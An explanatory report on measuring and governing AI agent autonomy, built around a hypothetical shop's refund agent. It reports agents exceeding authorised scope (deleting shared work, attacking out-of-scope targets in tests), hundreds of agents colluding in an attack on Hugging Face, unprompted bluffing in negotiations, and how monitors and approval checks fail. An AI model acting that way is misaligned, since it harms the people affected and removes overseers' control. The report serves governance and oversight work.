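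This test measures how much autonomy an agent can sustain, but the definition concerns how much it is designed to have. Suppose the shop lets an agent that performs poorly settle claims overnight with nobody on duty. The agent would need a lot of help in the test and might be rated level 2, even though it never consults anyone in use. The certificate would then make a dangerous arrangement look cautious. An issuer would have to record separately whether the agent stops to consult a person under its real settings and how well it performs when nobody is there.

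### Scoring autonomy from the code

A cheaper way to find out how much autonomy a developer has designed into an agent is to read the scaffold's code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy:

- the actions the system can take, from conversation only to running any code;
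- the environment, from tight limits to open access to the internet and the host computer;
- the flow of work between agents, from a fixed sequence to one with no set end;
- how often the system consults a person;
- what it records for people to inspect.

Some of these are easy to find. An AutoGen programmer sets human involvement with one parameter, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never".

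Three researchers scored ten applications for autonomy. They gave eight the highest score for actions and seven the highest score for human involvement, which means those seven never consult the user. The researchers' agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can add their own tools or use a second framework, so a reader may miss some of what an agent can do. This is a considerable weakness because the shop would want to know about actions first.

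The method doesn't require running the agent, so it is safe and could cover thousands of applications. But the settings are easy to misread. An agent set to "always" consult a person may continue after a delay if the programmer has also given it an automatic reply. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work unsupervised. A careful reader can discover both from the code, but not whether the person reads a request before approving it.

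### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies agents in use, drawing on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. Anthropic could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but in the API it could see only separate tool requests, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude classified the material because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

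The median Claude Code turn, from when the agent started working to when it stopped, took about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks and changes to the product contributed, along with the model's ability.

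Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, but concedes that this isn't directly comparable with the length of a turn. The estimate is also weak evidence because a 50% success rate is a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. The data on Anthropic's own staff is better evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This data has limits too, since Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and Anthropic's engineers know the product unusually well.

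People supervised agents differently as they gained experience. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These reasons show that users were present, but someone who notices that an agent is slow won't necessarily notice that a command is dangerous.

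Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This behaviour comes partly from training, so it is a propensity of the model, not a setting. If the shop switches to a model that asks fewer questions, its agent will become more autonomous even if nobody changes its permissions.

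Among the API requests, 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% (about 8,000 actions) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper limit because Claude sometimes misclassified requests as having human involvement. Involvement was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest work (87%).

The study covers one company's models, and software engineering made up nearly half of the API requests. Sampling by request gives extra weight to agents that take many small steps. Anthropic also couldn't see checks inside its customers' own systems or distinguish real actions from tests. The figures give a useful first picture of agents in early 2026, but a shop shouldn't take them as evidence about its own staff.

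### Identity, access and spending

The shop has more direct control over permissions, but the software that enforces them must first identify the agent making a request. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes registering each agent with its purpose, owner, risk class and tools. The record includes a hash, a short code computed from the agent's definition. If somebody edits a prompt or adds a tool, the hash no longer matches, and the software won't start the agent until somebody registers the new version. The hash doesn't detect changes the shop can't see, such as an update to the rented model.

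The refund agent should also have its own account. If it logs in as a member of staff, the payment records can't show which of them issued a refund, and the agent gets all of that person's permissions.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its job requires. The refund agent needs to read the logged-in customer's orders, but it doesn't need access to the whole customer database or permission to change prices. Safin and Balta distinguish changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or a pending record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment. If refunds stay pending for an hour, staff can cancel a bad one, so the shop can let the agent work with less supervision.

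Spending limits restrict how much the agent can do with the access it has. A limit has to cover all copies of the agent together, which is hard to enforce when they act simultaneously. Suppose $100 remains of the day's allowance and two copies check it at the same moment. Each sees enough left for a $90 refund, and the shop pays $180. To prevent this, the payment software should reserve the money before it confirms a refund. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the system they describe, whose shared record can lag when many agents act at once.

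### Policies that take earlier steps into account

Each of these permissions judges an action mostly by itself. An agent that may read customer records and may send email has everything it needs to email those records to a stranger, although each step is allowed. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want software to judge every proposed action in light of the path so far. They write a policy as a function:

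π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent's identity, P is the list of steps it has taken, and s* is the action it proposes. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would break rule j. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

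Suppose the shop rates the sensitivity of data from 0 to 5 and gives bank details a 4. Under one example policy, the score for a message to an outsider is the highest sensitivity rating of any data the agent has accessed, divided by 5. The same email to a courier scores 0 if the agent has read nothing sensitive and 0.8 if it has read a customer's bank details. Depending on the score, the software allows the email, pauses for a person to decide or blocks it. Other policies require a recorded approval before any external action, or a privacy check before the agent uses personal data.

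The software combines all the policies into one score:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

If one policy returns 0.8 and another 0.5, v is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5), or 0.9. The formula can produce false alarms. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, which might block a harmless email. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent, but policies about the same email are seldom independent. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running a new policy without enforcing it, to see what it would have blocked. They also admit that nobody yet has the data to turn such scores into real probabilities.

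They argue that checks at design time are insufficient, partly because, as Foster said, an agent works out its steps as it runs, so there is no single behaviour to verify beforehand. An agent that can run code may also make itself new tools. Several agents can also jointly break a rule that none of them breaks alone. In a bank, for example, an advisory agent that has read about a secret deal might delegate work to a trading agent that must not receive information about the deal.

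From this they conclude that a rule about earlier steps can be enforced only while the agent runs. That is slightly too strong, because a designer can always enforce a stricter rule in advance. For example, an agent without an email tool will never email anyone's bank details. Checking each email as it comes lets the shop keep the tool for its many harmless uses, so much of the benefit is that the agent can do more useful work.

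The policies constrain the agent only if every action has to pass through them. An agent that can run code may reach a service by a route the software doesn't monitor. If the policy software fails, the shop must either stop all refunds or let the agent continue unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping when regulation requires the guarantee. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing this kind of software.

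### How well people review requests

When software can't judge an action, it can ask a person to approve it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* takes an earlier figure of 93% as a sign that human review isn't working as designed. But a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of this, because most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them.

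For an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm to take part in a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated check rather than a person reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

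The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so adding their review would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also became less careful as the number of requests grew, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Asking for approval less often should help, but it won't be enough, because even early in a session the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

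These testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so the owner of a real database would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans that month, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's data from real use also suggest that auto mode is safer than manual approval, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the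 automated check missed 17%.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of single actions. Users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they detect danger, but it suggests they read the plans. This favours having staff approve the whole plan, as described earlier, rather than each step.

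The request should also show what led up to it. A reviewer is likely to say yes quickly to "Approve a $90 refund?", but "Approve a $90 refund, the sixth to this account today?" gives them a reason to stop. Kaptein and colleagues also make this point about context, and suggest that software should decide which cases a person should review. They warn that sending every action to a reviewer could satisfy the wording of the European Union's rules on human oversight while defeating their purpose. Anthropic likewise advises governments against requiring approval for every action, and although it has a commercial interest in that advice, its experiment supports it.

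Safin and Balta distinguish two ways to bring in a person. A checkpoint always stops the agent at the same step, such as any refund above $100. With escalation, the agent stops when it judges that it can't handle a case, for instance because a customer's story is contradictory. Escalation saves staff time but depends on the model recognising its own limits, so the shop should use checkpoints wherever a mistake would be expensive. It can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a made-up claim that they should refuse.

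### Agents that exceed their authorised scope

All these measures are meant to keep an agent within its authorised scope. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes everyday cases in which an agent exceeded that scope while trying to help, for example by deleting shared work after misreading an instruction.

Tests and incidents in 2026 involved much more serious behaviour. TNW reported in September on simulated runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its scope, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra ran without OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, so its rate doesn't describe the public product.

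The OpenAI test described earlier had the opposite result. Sol often exceeded its authority and Astra never did. The tests used different tasks and conditions, and neither shows which model is more likely to stay within its scope in general. A buyer who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been far too confident in Astra.

Agents can also cause problems by working together, as METR described in its account of the July attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

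This weakens the assumption Kaptein and colleagues made in March that current agents don't plan their way around the systems that govern them. It also strengthens their case for a record shared across agents, since a rule applied to one agent's path could miss an attack divided among hundreds. But the record helps only if the agents' messages pass through software the organisation can see.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had reportedly not stayed reliably within its authorised scope. If the report is accurate, OpenAI treated staying within scope as an engineering requirement, tested the model against it and withheld the model because it failed.

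### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues wrote *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) at Hugging Face, more than a year before the attack on the company. The paper ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths through the program, selects tools and their inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

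They argue that people give up some control at each level, and that most of the risks grow as a result. At a low level, an inaccurate model gives a wrong answer. With tools, it takes a wrong action, and over many steps one error leads to others. At all but the highest level, developers still determine what code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance. An agent that writes its own code may act in ways that nobody foresaw, and may override the controls meant to stop it.

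Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can bring benefits such as efficiency, but they find no clear benefit in giving up human control entirely. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

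Which agents the argument would prohibit depends on the definition of "fully autonomous". In the paper's table of levels, any agent that creates and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere, the term covers only agents that can do so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a secure test environment. The argument is much more convincing for this narrower group. But the July attack shows that an agent can belong to it without its developer knowing, because the agent's constraints may fail.

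Their evidence comes from published research and from company and news accounts of agents, so it identifies ways risk could grow but doesn't measure how fast it grows. Their preferred alternative depends on people using the control they keep. A semi-autonomous agent whose reviewer approves five in six dangerous commands may be riskier than a more autonomous one with a good automated check.

One reply, from Safin and Balta, is that high autonomy can be acceptable if the agent's reach is small. One of their examples is an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page. It works almost entirely alone but can't change any official record. Citing Mitchell and colleagues, they are far more cautious about an agent that files contracts or makes purchases without approval. Their view is a conceptual sketch with worked examples from government offices, and they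 haven't measured where combinations of autonomy and reach stop being acceptable.

The shop could apply the same idea to its overnight claims. If the agent can only issue refunds, and the payment software stops at $2,000 a night, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a night in refunds, whatever the model does. It can then decide whether answering customers overnight is worth that risk. No comparable figure exists for an agent that can write and run code on the open internet, and there Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger case.

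Limiting an agent to reading and reporting doesn't remove every serious risk, because people may act on a false report. In 1980, bomber crews rushed to their stations after computers wrongly reported Soviet missiles.

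## Whether memory, planning and autonomy add up to agency

The shop's agent could spread an $1,800 claim over twenty refunds on twenty different days only if it could plan the split, remember the plan from day to day and pay without asking anyone. The danger comes from the combination of these abilities, so the shop can stop this particular scheme by removing any one of them. An organisation therefore has to decide whether to govern memory, planning and autonomous action separately or as parts of something larger, which many researchers call agency.

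### What each added freedom changes

Control engineers study feedback loops, in which a system measures something, acts on it and measures again, as a thermostat does. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, place an AI agent inside such a loop. They define agency as the authority to change parts of the controller while it is running, and autonomy as the ability to act without outside intervention under fixed rules. By these definitions, a thermostat has autonomy but no agency, because it can't change its own rule for turning on the heating.

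They distinguish five levels of agency, each including the freedoms of the levels below it. The last column shows how each level applies to the shop.

| Level | What the system may change while running | Resulting kind of system | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed | Treats every claim by the same rules |
| 2 | Its memory and internal settings | Varies over time | Lets notes on past claims influence the next one |
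| 3 | Its choice of tool or strategy | Switches between modes | Chooses a quick check or a full investigation |
| 4 | How its components connect | Changes structure in jumps | Adds a fraud check or leaves it out |
| 5 | Its goals | Also redesigns itself | Decides to reduce complaints instead of applying the policy |

A test result for a level 1 agent stays valid as long as the agent and the claims stay the same. At level 2, the result applies only to the agent with the memory it had when tested. At level 3, the tester has to check how the agent switches between strategies as well as the strategies themselves. A level 5 agent can abandon the goal it is being tested on, unless the designer restricts it to a list of permitted goals.

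The freedoms can also interfere with one another. Eslami and Yu simulated a system with two controllers, each of which would bring it to rest if left alone, and found that switching between them too often made it unstable. For a system that adapts, switches and reacts with some delay, they calculate a safety margin:

λ = γ − Lρ − βτ − ln(ν)/T

Here γ is how fast the system settles when nothing else changes, ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the total delay, and T is the average time between switches. L and β measure how sensitive the system is to adaptation and delay, and ν measures how far one switch can set it back. The system settles if λ is positive.

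In their simulation, the margin γ is 0.609, L is 0.8 and ν is 2.2. With no delay, adapting at a rate of 0.4 uses 0.320 of the margin, and switching every two seconds uses 0.394. Either one alone leaves λ positive, but together they use 0.714, which lowers λ to −0.105. The system is then no longer guaranteed to settle, though it still might, because the condition is deliberately cautious.

The paper's examples illustrate this point less clearly. The stable example has a margin of 0.217 and the unstable one has a margin of −4.662. In the unstable example, adaptation reduces the margin by 2.800 and switching reduces it by 1.971, so either one would have made the margin negative without the other.

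The shop can't apply this formula to its agent. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for a language model, and they leave out the ambiguity of ordinary language. A refund agent also has no single state of rest to return to. But it could plausibly have a similar problem. Suppose its notes about fraud make it stricter, and its notes about angry customers make it more lenient. A lenient week attracts fraudsters, the resulting notes make the agent strict, honest customers complain, and it becomes lenient again. This could happen even if the memory store and both strategies had passed their own tests. One remedy from the paper is to make the agent keep its current strategy until the evidence clearly favours the other.

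The puzzle games described earlier are better evidence that the properties interact in language models. Extra reasoning effort helped GPT-6 Astra far less once the scaffold preserved its reasoning. A test with a single memory setting would not have shown this difference.

The shop can check for such effects by running four versions of its agent: one with memory, one with free choice of tools, one with both and one with neither. If only the version with both starts splitting claims, testing each feature separately would have missed the problem. Ten such features would give 1,024 versions, so the shop would have to test only the combinations that worry it most, though a daily limit in the payment code works in every version.

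### Agentic profiles

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), a preprint of work that *Nature* published in August 2026, proposes a profile that describes an agent on four scales. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect the surroundings, and depends on how much the agent controls and how consequential its environment is. Goal complexity is how difficult a goal the agent can pursue, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do.

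| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Minor effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stands ready to take over | Minor effects through people, or substantial ones in a simulation | One goal that needs a complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
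| 3 | Does most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions | Minor physical effects, substantial ones through people, or near-full control of a simulation | Divides a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects, or near-full control through people | Balances and orders many difficult subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
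| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Near-full control of a physical environment | Also creates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

They then rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

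AlphaGo chooses its own moves in the board game Go but cannot affect anything outside the game. ChatGPT-3.5, as a plain chatbot, influences the world only through people who act on its answers. Claude can also operate a browser and call other software. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, but it only drives.

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy level, so that level alone is a poor guide to the harm a system could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each scale for a different decision. Autonomy indicates how closely to monitor an agent, and efficacy indicates how strong its safety measures should be. As goals become more complex, it is harder for people to check whether the agent did what they wanted. Generality helps a regulator decide whether rules for one sector are enough.

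Each profile applies to a particular deployment. Connecting tools can raise a model's efficacy, and adding memory can raise its goal complexity by letting the agent pursue a goal for longer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify how large a change should require a new profile.

They also leave measurement for later work. They assigned the levels by judgement and provide no test that others could use to check them. For goal complexity, they suggest comparing the length of an agent's tasks with the time people need for them, much as METR does. For efficacy, they suggest "empowerment", a measure of how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later perceive. They haven't validated either measure for this purpose, and they acknowledge that their efficacy table may need to account for speed, scale and reversibility.

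The refund agent is hard to place in that table. Effects count as mediated if a person has to act on the agent's output, and as physical if the agent handles tangible objects. A refund tool moves real money without needing a person to act on its output or handling anything tangible. The shop would have to choose a category by analogy, and the choice could raise or lower the agent's efficacy by one level.

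### The Functional Intentionality Test

Chiappetta and Mahari propose a single score for an AI system's "intentionality", by which they mean a pattern of behaviour, without claiming that the system is conscious. They take the score's five dimensions from the criteria that lawyers and philosophers use to infer a person's intent, and an evaluator rates each dimension from 0 to 4.

| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
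|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Only reacts | Can restate a goal but is easily diverted | Keeps a goal within one context | Keeps it despite distractions | Keeps it across contexts |
| Foresight | None | Predicts trivial consequences | Predicts direct consequences | Predicts delayed or indirect ones | Reliably compares many possible futures |
| Volition | Acts only when prompted | Fills small gaps | Starts simple subtasks or seeks clarification | Starts multi-step plans or uses tools unprompted | Directs itself across contexts |
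| Temporal commitment | Abandons tasks at once | Persists for 2–3 steps | Completes medium-length tasks | Keeps long plans through mild disruption | Withstands severe or hostile disruption |
| Coherence | Contradicts itself | Partly consistent | Mostly consistent, with breakdowns | Consistent in complex tasks | Consistent across contexts |

The evaluator first adapts the tasks to the system's intended use. Some tasks are artificial and have known answers, some are realistic, and others put the system under stress. For the refund agent, the evaluator might test temporal commitment by interrupting a claim halfway through to see whether the agent resumes it. To test volition, the evaluator could send a vague complaint that doesn't ask for money and see whether the agent starts a refund anyway. To score coherence, the evaluator could compare the agent's stated reason for a decision with what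 it did. These tests use only observable behaviour, so an outsider can run them without access to the model's weights. Where the scores depend on human judgement, several people should score the same behaviour to check that they agree.

The FIT score is the average of the five:

FIT = (P + F + V + T + C) / 5

A score below 1 gives intentionality level 0, and levels 1 to 4 start at scores of 1, 2, 3 and 3.6. Standard monitoring is enough at the lowest levels. At moderate levels, Chiappetta and Mahari recommend approval steps, restricted tools and detailed logs. At the highest levels, they add compulsory approval of high-impact actions, isolation from other systems and continuous evaluation. They think developers should keep systems at a level that suits the context, such as 1 or 2, instead of letting them reach the highest level by default.

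Nobody has published a FIT score for a real system. The paper's one example is an imagined assistant that drafts contracts and scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. The paper doesn't include the assistant's score on each dimension. If the overall score were exactly 3.0, a rater who marked one dimension a point lower would bring it down to 2.8, which is level 2, so the assistant's oversight could depend on who rated it.

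There is therefore no evidence that the scores predict anything beyond the test. To test this, researchers would have to score a range of agents, record their unauthorised actions and serious mistakes in use, and check whether the scores predicted these better than a list of each agent's tools.

The scoring rule gives some reason to expect a weak relationship. Purpose and temporal commitment both reward persistence through disruption, so the rule counts persistence twice. Foresight also raises the score, so shortening an agent's planning horizon, which probably makes it less safe, could move it to a level with less oversight. None of the five dimensions measures how much money, data or equipment the agent can affect.

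### Agency as a judgement by other people

A more basic objection is that agency is not a quantity that can be measured. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another and is inseparable from holding one another accountable. They cite an experiment in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent, while others who talked to the same kind of system did not. If agency depends on the observer and the setting, it makes no sense to say that a model has "increasing agency".

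They examined six definitions from 1990s AI research. All six included control over behaviour and the ability to direct it towards a goal, but only one included any form of accountability, which was an obligation to return favours. They criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for building a framework on such definitions without questioning them.

Timaite and Castelle also warn that the vocabulary of agency benefits AI companies. If the public comes to see an AI system as an agent in its own right, its maker can blame the system for a harmful action, which some critics call "agency washing". Companies have an incentive to do this, but there is little evidence that it works. Research that Timaite and Castelle cite suggests that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to blame. Timaite and Castelle want regulators to license what a system may do and decide who is responsible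 for it. California has done this for driverless cars and has sometimes withdrawn the licence.

One reply is that most of the useful measurements don't need the word "agency". Whether a note still exists after thirty days and how many steps an agent completes before making a mistake don't depend on anyone's view of the agent. Eslami and Yu could call their subject "authority to change the controller" without changing any of their equations. Something relational can also have an exact size, as a debt does in dollars even though it exists only between people or institutions that recognise it.

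The objection is stronger against a FIT score, because Chiappetta and Mahari want the score to show when behaviour begins to fill "the functional role of intent". Courts and other people assign that role, and a test of behaviour can only inform their decision.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, take a position between the two sides. They describe agents by seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of these without outside control. They decline to rank agents on one scale, but they think the capacities belong together because each helps the others work. For example, an agent needs expectations to learn by comparing them with what happened. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and responds to dust has a modest form of agency, while a speck of dust blown along the same path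 has none, whatever an observer thinks. The links between the capacities are a good reason to study them in combination, but they don't settle who should be held responsible for a wrong refund.

### How courts infer intent

Courts can't observe people's intentions directly either. *The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, describes *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case in which a man claimed he was joking when he agreed to sell his farm. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct reasonably suggested he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew or intended. American statutes recognise contracts made by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed the deal.

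Gervais and Nay conclude that an AI system's conduct can count as intentional for a particular legal purpose without the system becoming a legal person. The conduct is attributed to whoever deployed the system. If the refund agent promises a customer $400 and she reasonably relies on the promise, the shop will struggle to argue that the software exceeded its authority. Giving an agent wider discretion generally increases the shop's legal risk.

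This answers much of the worry about blame, at least for contracts, because the company can't avoid responsibility by pointing to its agent's independence. It also seems to narrow the responsibility gap that Chiappetta and Mahari describe. Criminal law is harder, since punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Gervais and Nay reject the idea of a guilty machine and would ask whether the people who deployed it recklessly ignored a known risk. Their account mostly concerns American law, and it may be harsh on a shop that rents a model and knows little about how it behaves.

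They support the argument with two experiments. In the first, an agent had to set up a piece of server software despite missing components, blocked permissions and other faults. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up but never substituted a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. They always reached agreement and used bluffs nobody had asked for, such as invented budget limits.

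The results are suggestive but limited. The 50 trials showed no goal substitution, but if they were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. All of the trials used the same programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation of the results, with little human direction. Bluffing matters more to a business than persistence, because a company that has read about the bluffing and still sends an agent to negotiate will find it harder to claim that a false statement was unexpected.

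### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the shop tests two agents. The night agent settles claims while the staff are asleep, and the adviser helps the staff during the day. The scores in this example are invented.

| | Night agent | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 3 | 3 |
| Foresight | 1 | 4 |
| Volition | 3 | 0 |
| Temporal commitment | 3 | 2 |
| Coherence | 2 | 3 |
| FIT score | 2.4 | 2.4 |
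| Intentionality level | 2 | 2 |

If both can pay refunds from the shop's account, the night agent is the greater risk. It starts payments unprompted, continues them after an interruption and foresees only trivial consequences, while the adviser waits for a request. This difference is visible in the separate scores but not in the level. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest restricting unprompted tool use or long tasks when volition and commitment are high but foresight is limited, which would be sensible here. The shop needs only the separate scores to follow that advice.

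Now suppose the shop moves the night agent to a test system with invented customers and removes the cap on the adviser's payments. The adviser becomes the greater risk, because one mistaken request from a member of staff could cost the shop thousands of dollars. The FIT scores can stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale would register the change, as long as its score is kept separate from the other three, as they keep it. Adding the scores would be a mistake, because the Waymo car would total 14 and Claude 13, although only the car can hit a pedestrian.

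The night agent would stand out on the control-theoretic levels if it also rewrites its notes and chooses its own tools, but those levels don't measure money either. Timaite and Castelle would want the shop to establish who answers for each agent. That is good advice whatever the scores are, but the person responsible still has to work out which agent needs the tighter cap. In Gervais and Nay's view, the shop is exposed to claims over both agents' real dealings with customers, and this exposure grows with the authority it has given them.

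A company with hundreds of agents may still want a single number for deciding which to examine first. The most each agent could lose or damage before anyone noticed would probably work better than its FIT score. For an agent whose only access is a capped payment tool, that number is already in the payment code.

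## What an organisation does: requirements, tests, release decisions and monitoring

Before the shop releases the refund agent, someone has to choose which possible failures need a requirement, decide how much evidence is enough, and take responsibility for approving the release, because the shop has no single score it can use to make that decision. Singapore's government has published two procedures for organisations that deploy agents, and the largest AI developers have written policies for their own models.

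### From a list of risks to a list of controls

The Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which Khoo and colleagues developed largely at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, divides the sources of risk into components, design and capabilities. Components are the parts of a single agent: the model, instructions, tools and memory. Design covers how agents pass work to one another, what each may access, and what the software records. Capabilities are the actions the system can take. Every agent has components and a design, so all agents share the risks that come from these. Capabilities add more risks, which is why an agent that can make payments gets closer scrutiny than one that only searches the web.

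An organisation lists the risks in a register, where each entry combines a source, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The failure may be that the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it or a tool malfunctions. One entry for the shop could be "a customer plants a false approval in the memory store, and the agent pays a fraudulent claim", where the source is memory, the failure is manipulation and the harm is fraud. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or a real case supports. This keeps the register short, but it could leave out a failure that nobody has recorded yet.

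The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drops those below its thresholds. The remaining risks need controls, which come in three tiers. An organisation must adopt cardinal controls exactly as written. It should adopt standard controls or adapt them to its system. Best-practice controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. Development teams declare their agent's capabilities, risks and controls on a form, which a central team checks.

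Two invented examples show how much the thresholds affect the number of risks a company keeps. One company starts with 38 possible risks for a research assistant and keeps those that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. Another starts with 48 risks for an agent that builds web apps and keeps 25, partly because it sets the likelihood threshold at 3.

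Requiring both scores excludes a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2, however catastrophic it would be. The shop should keep every risk with an impact of 5. The likelihood scores are also rather imprecise. In the second example, the risk that the agent deletes a database gets a 4, but another team could reasonably give it a 2, since according to the explanation such failures are relatively rare and hard to reproduce.

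Khoo and colleagues discuss a rival proposal that rates a system's decision authority, autonomy and accountability, and adds controls when a rating crosses a threshold. They find the idea appealing but doubt that organisations can measure these dimensions accurately or set the thresholds correctly. Their own thresholds have the same weakness, but a wrong score for one risk affects only a few controls, while a wrong score for an agent's overall autonomy could affect all of them. Nobody has yet tested whether using the register reduces incidents, and they leave that to later work. They also accept that a combination of capabilities can create risks that remain after an organisation has applied the controls.

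### Singapore's guidance for deployers

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers the whole life of an agent and refers readers to GovTech's framework for a fuller list of controls. The first version appeared in January, and version 1.5 followed in May after comments from more than 60 companies. The update added advice on changing a running system and on checking whether human reviewers are still paying attention. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

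The framework recommends setting limits in software rather than through instructions in a prompt. If an agent must follow a fixed procedure, for example, programmers should build its steps into the workflow. The framework also makes senior managers responsible for deciding what the agent may be used for, the product team for building and testing it, and the security team for looking for ways to attack it. Because the product team tests its own work, the shop should have somebody else write the test claims and keep them secret.

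One of its case studies comes from Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample of these every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the solution. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

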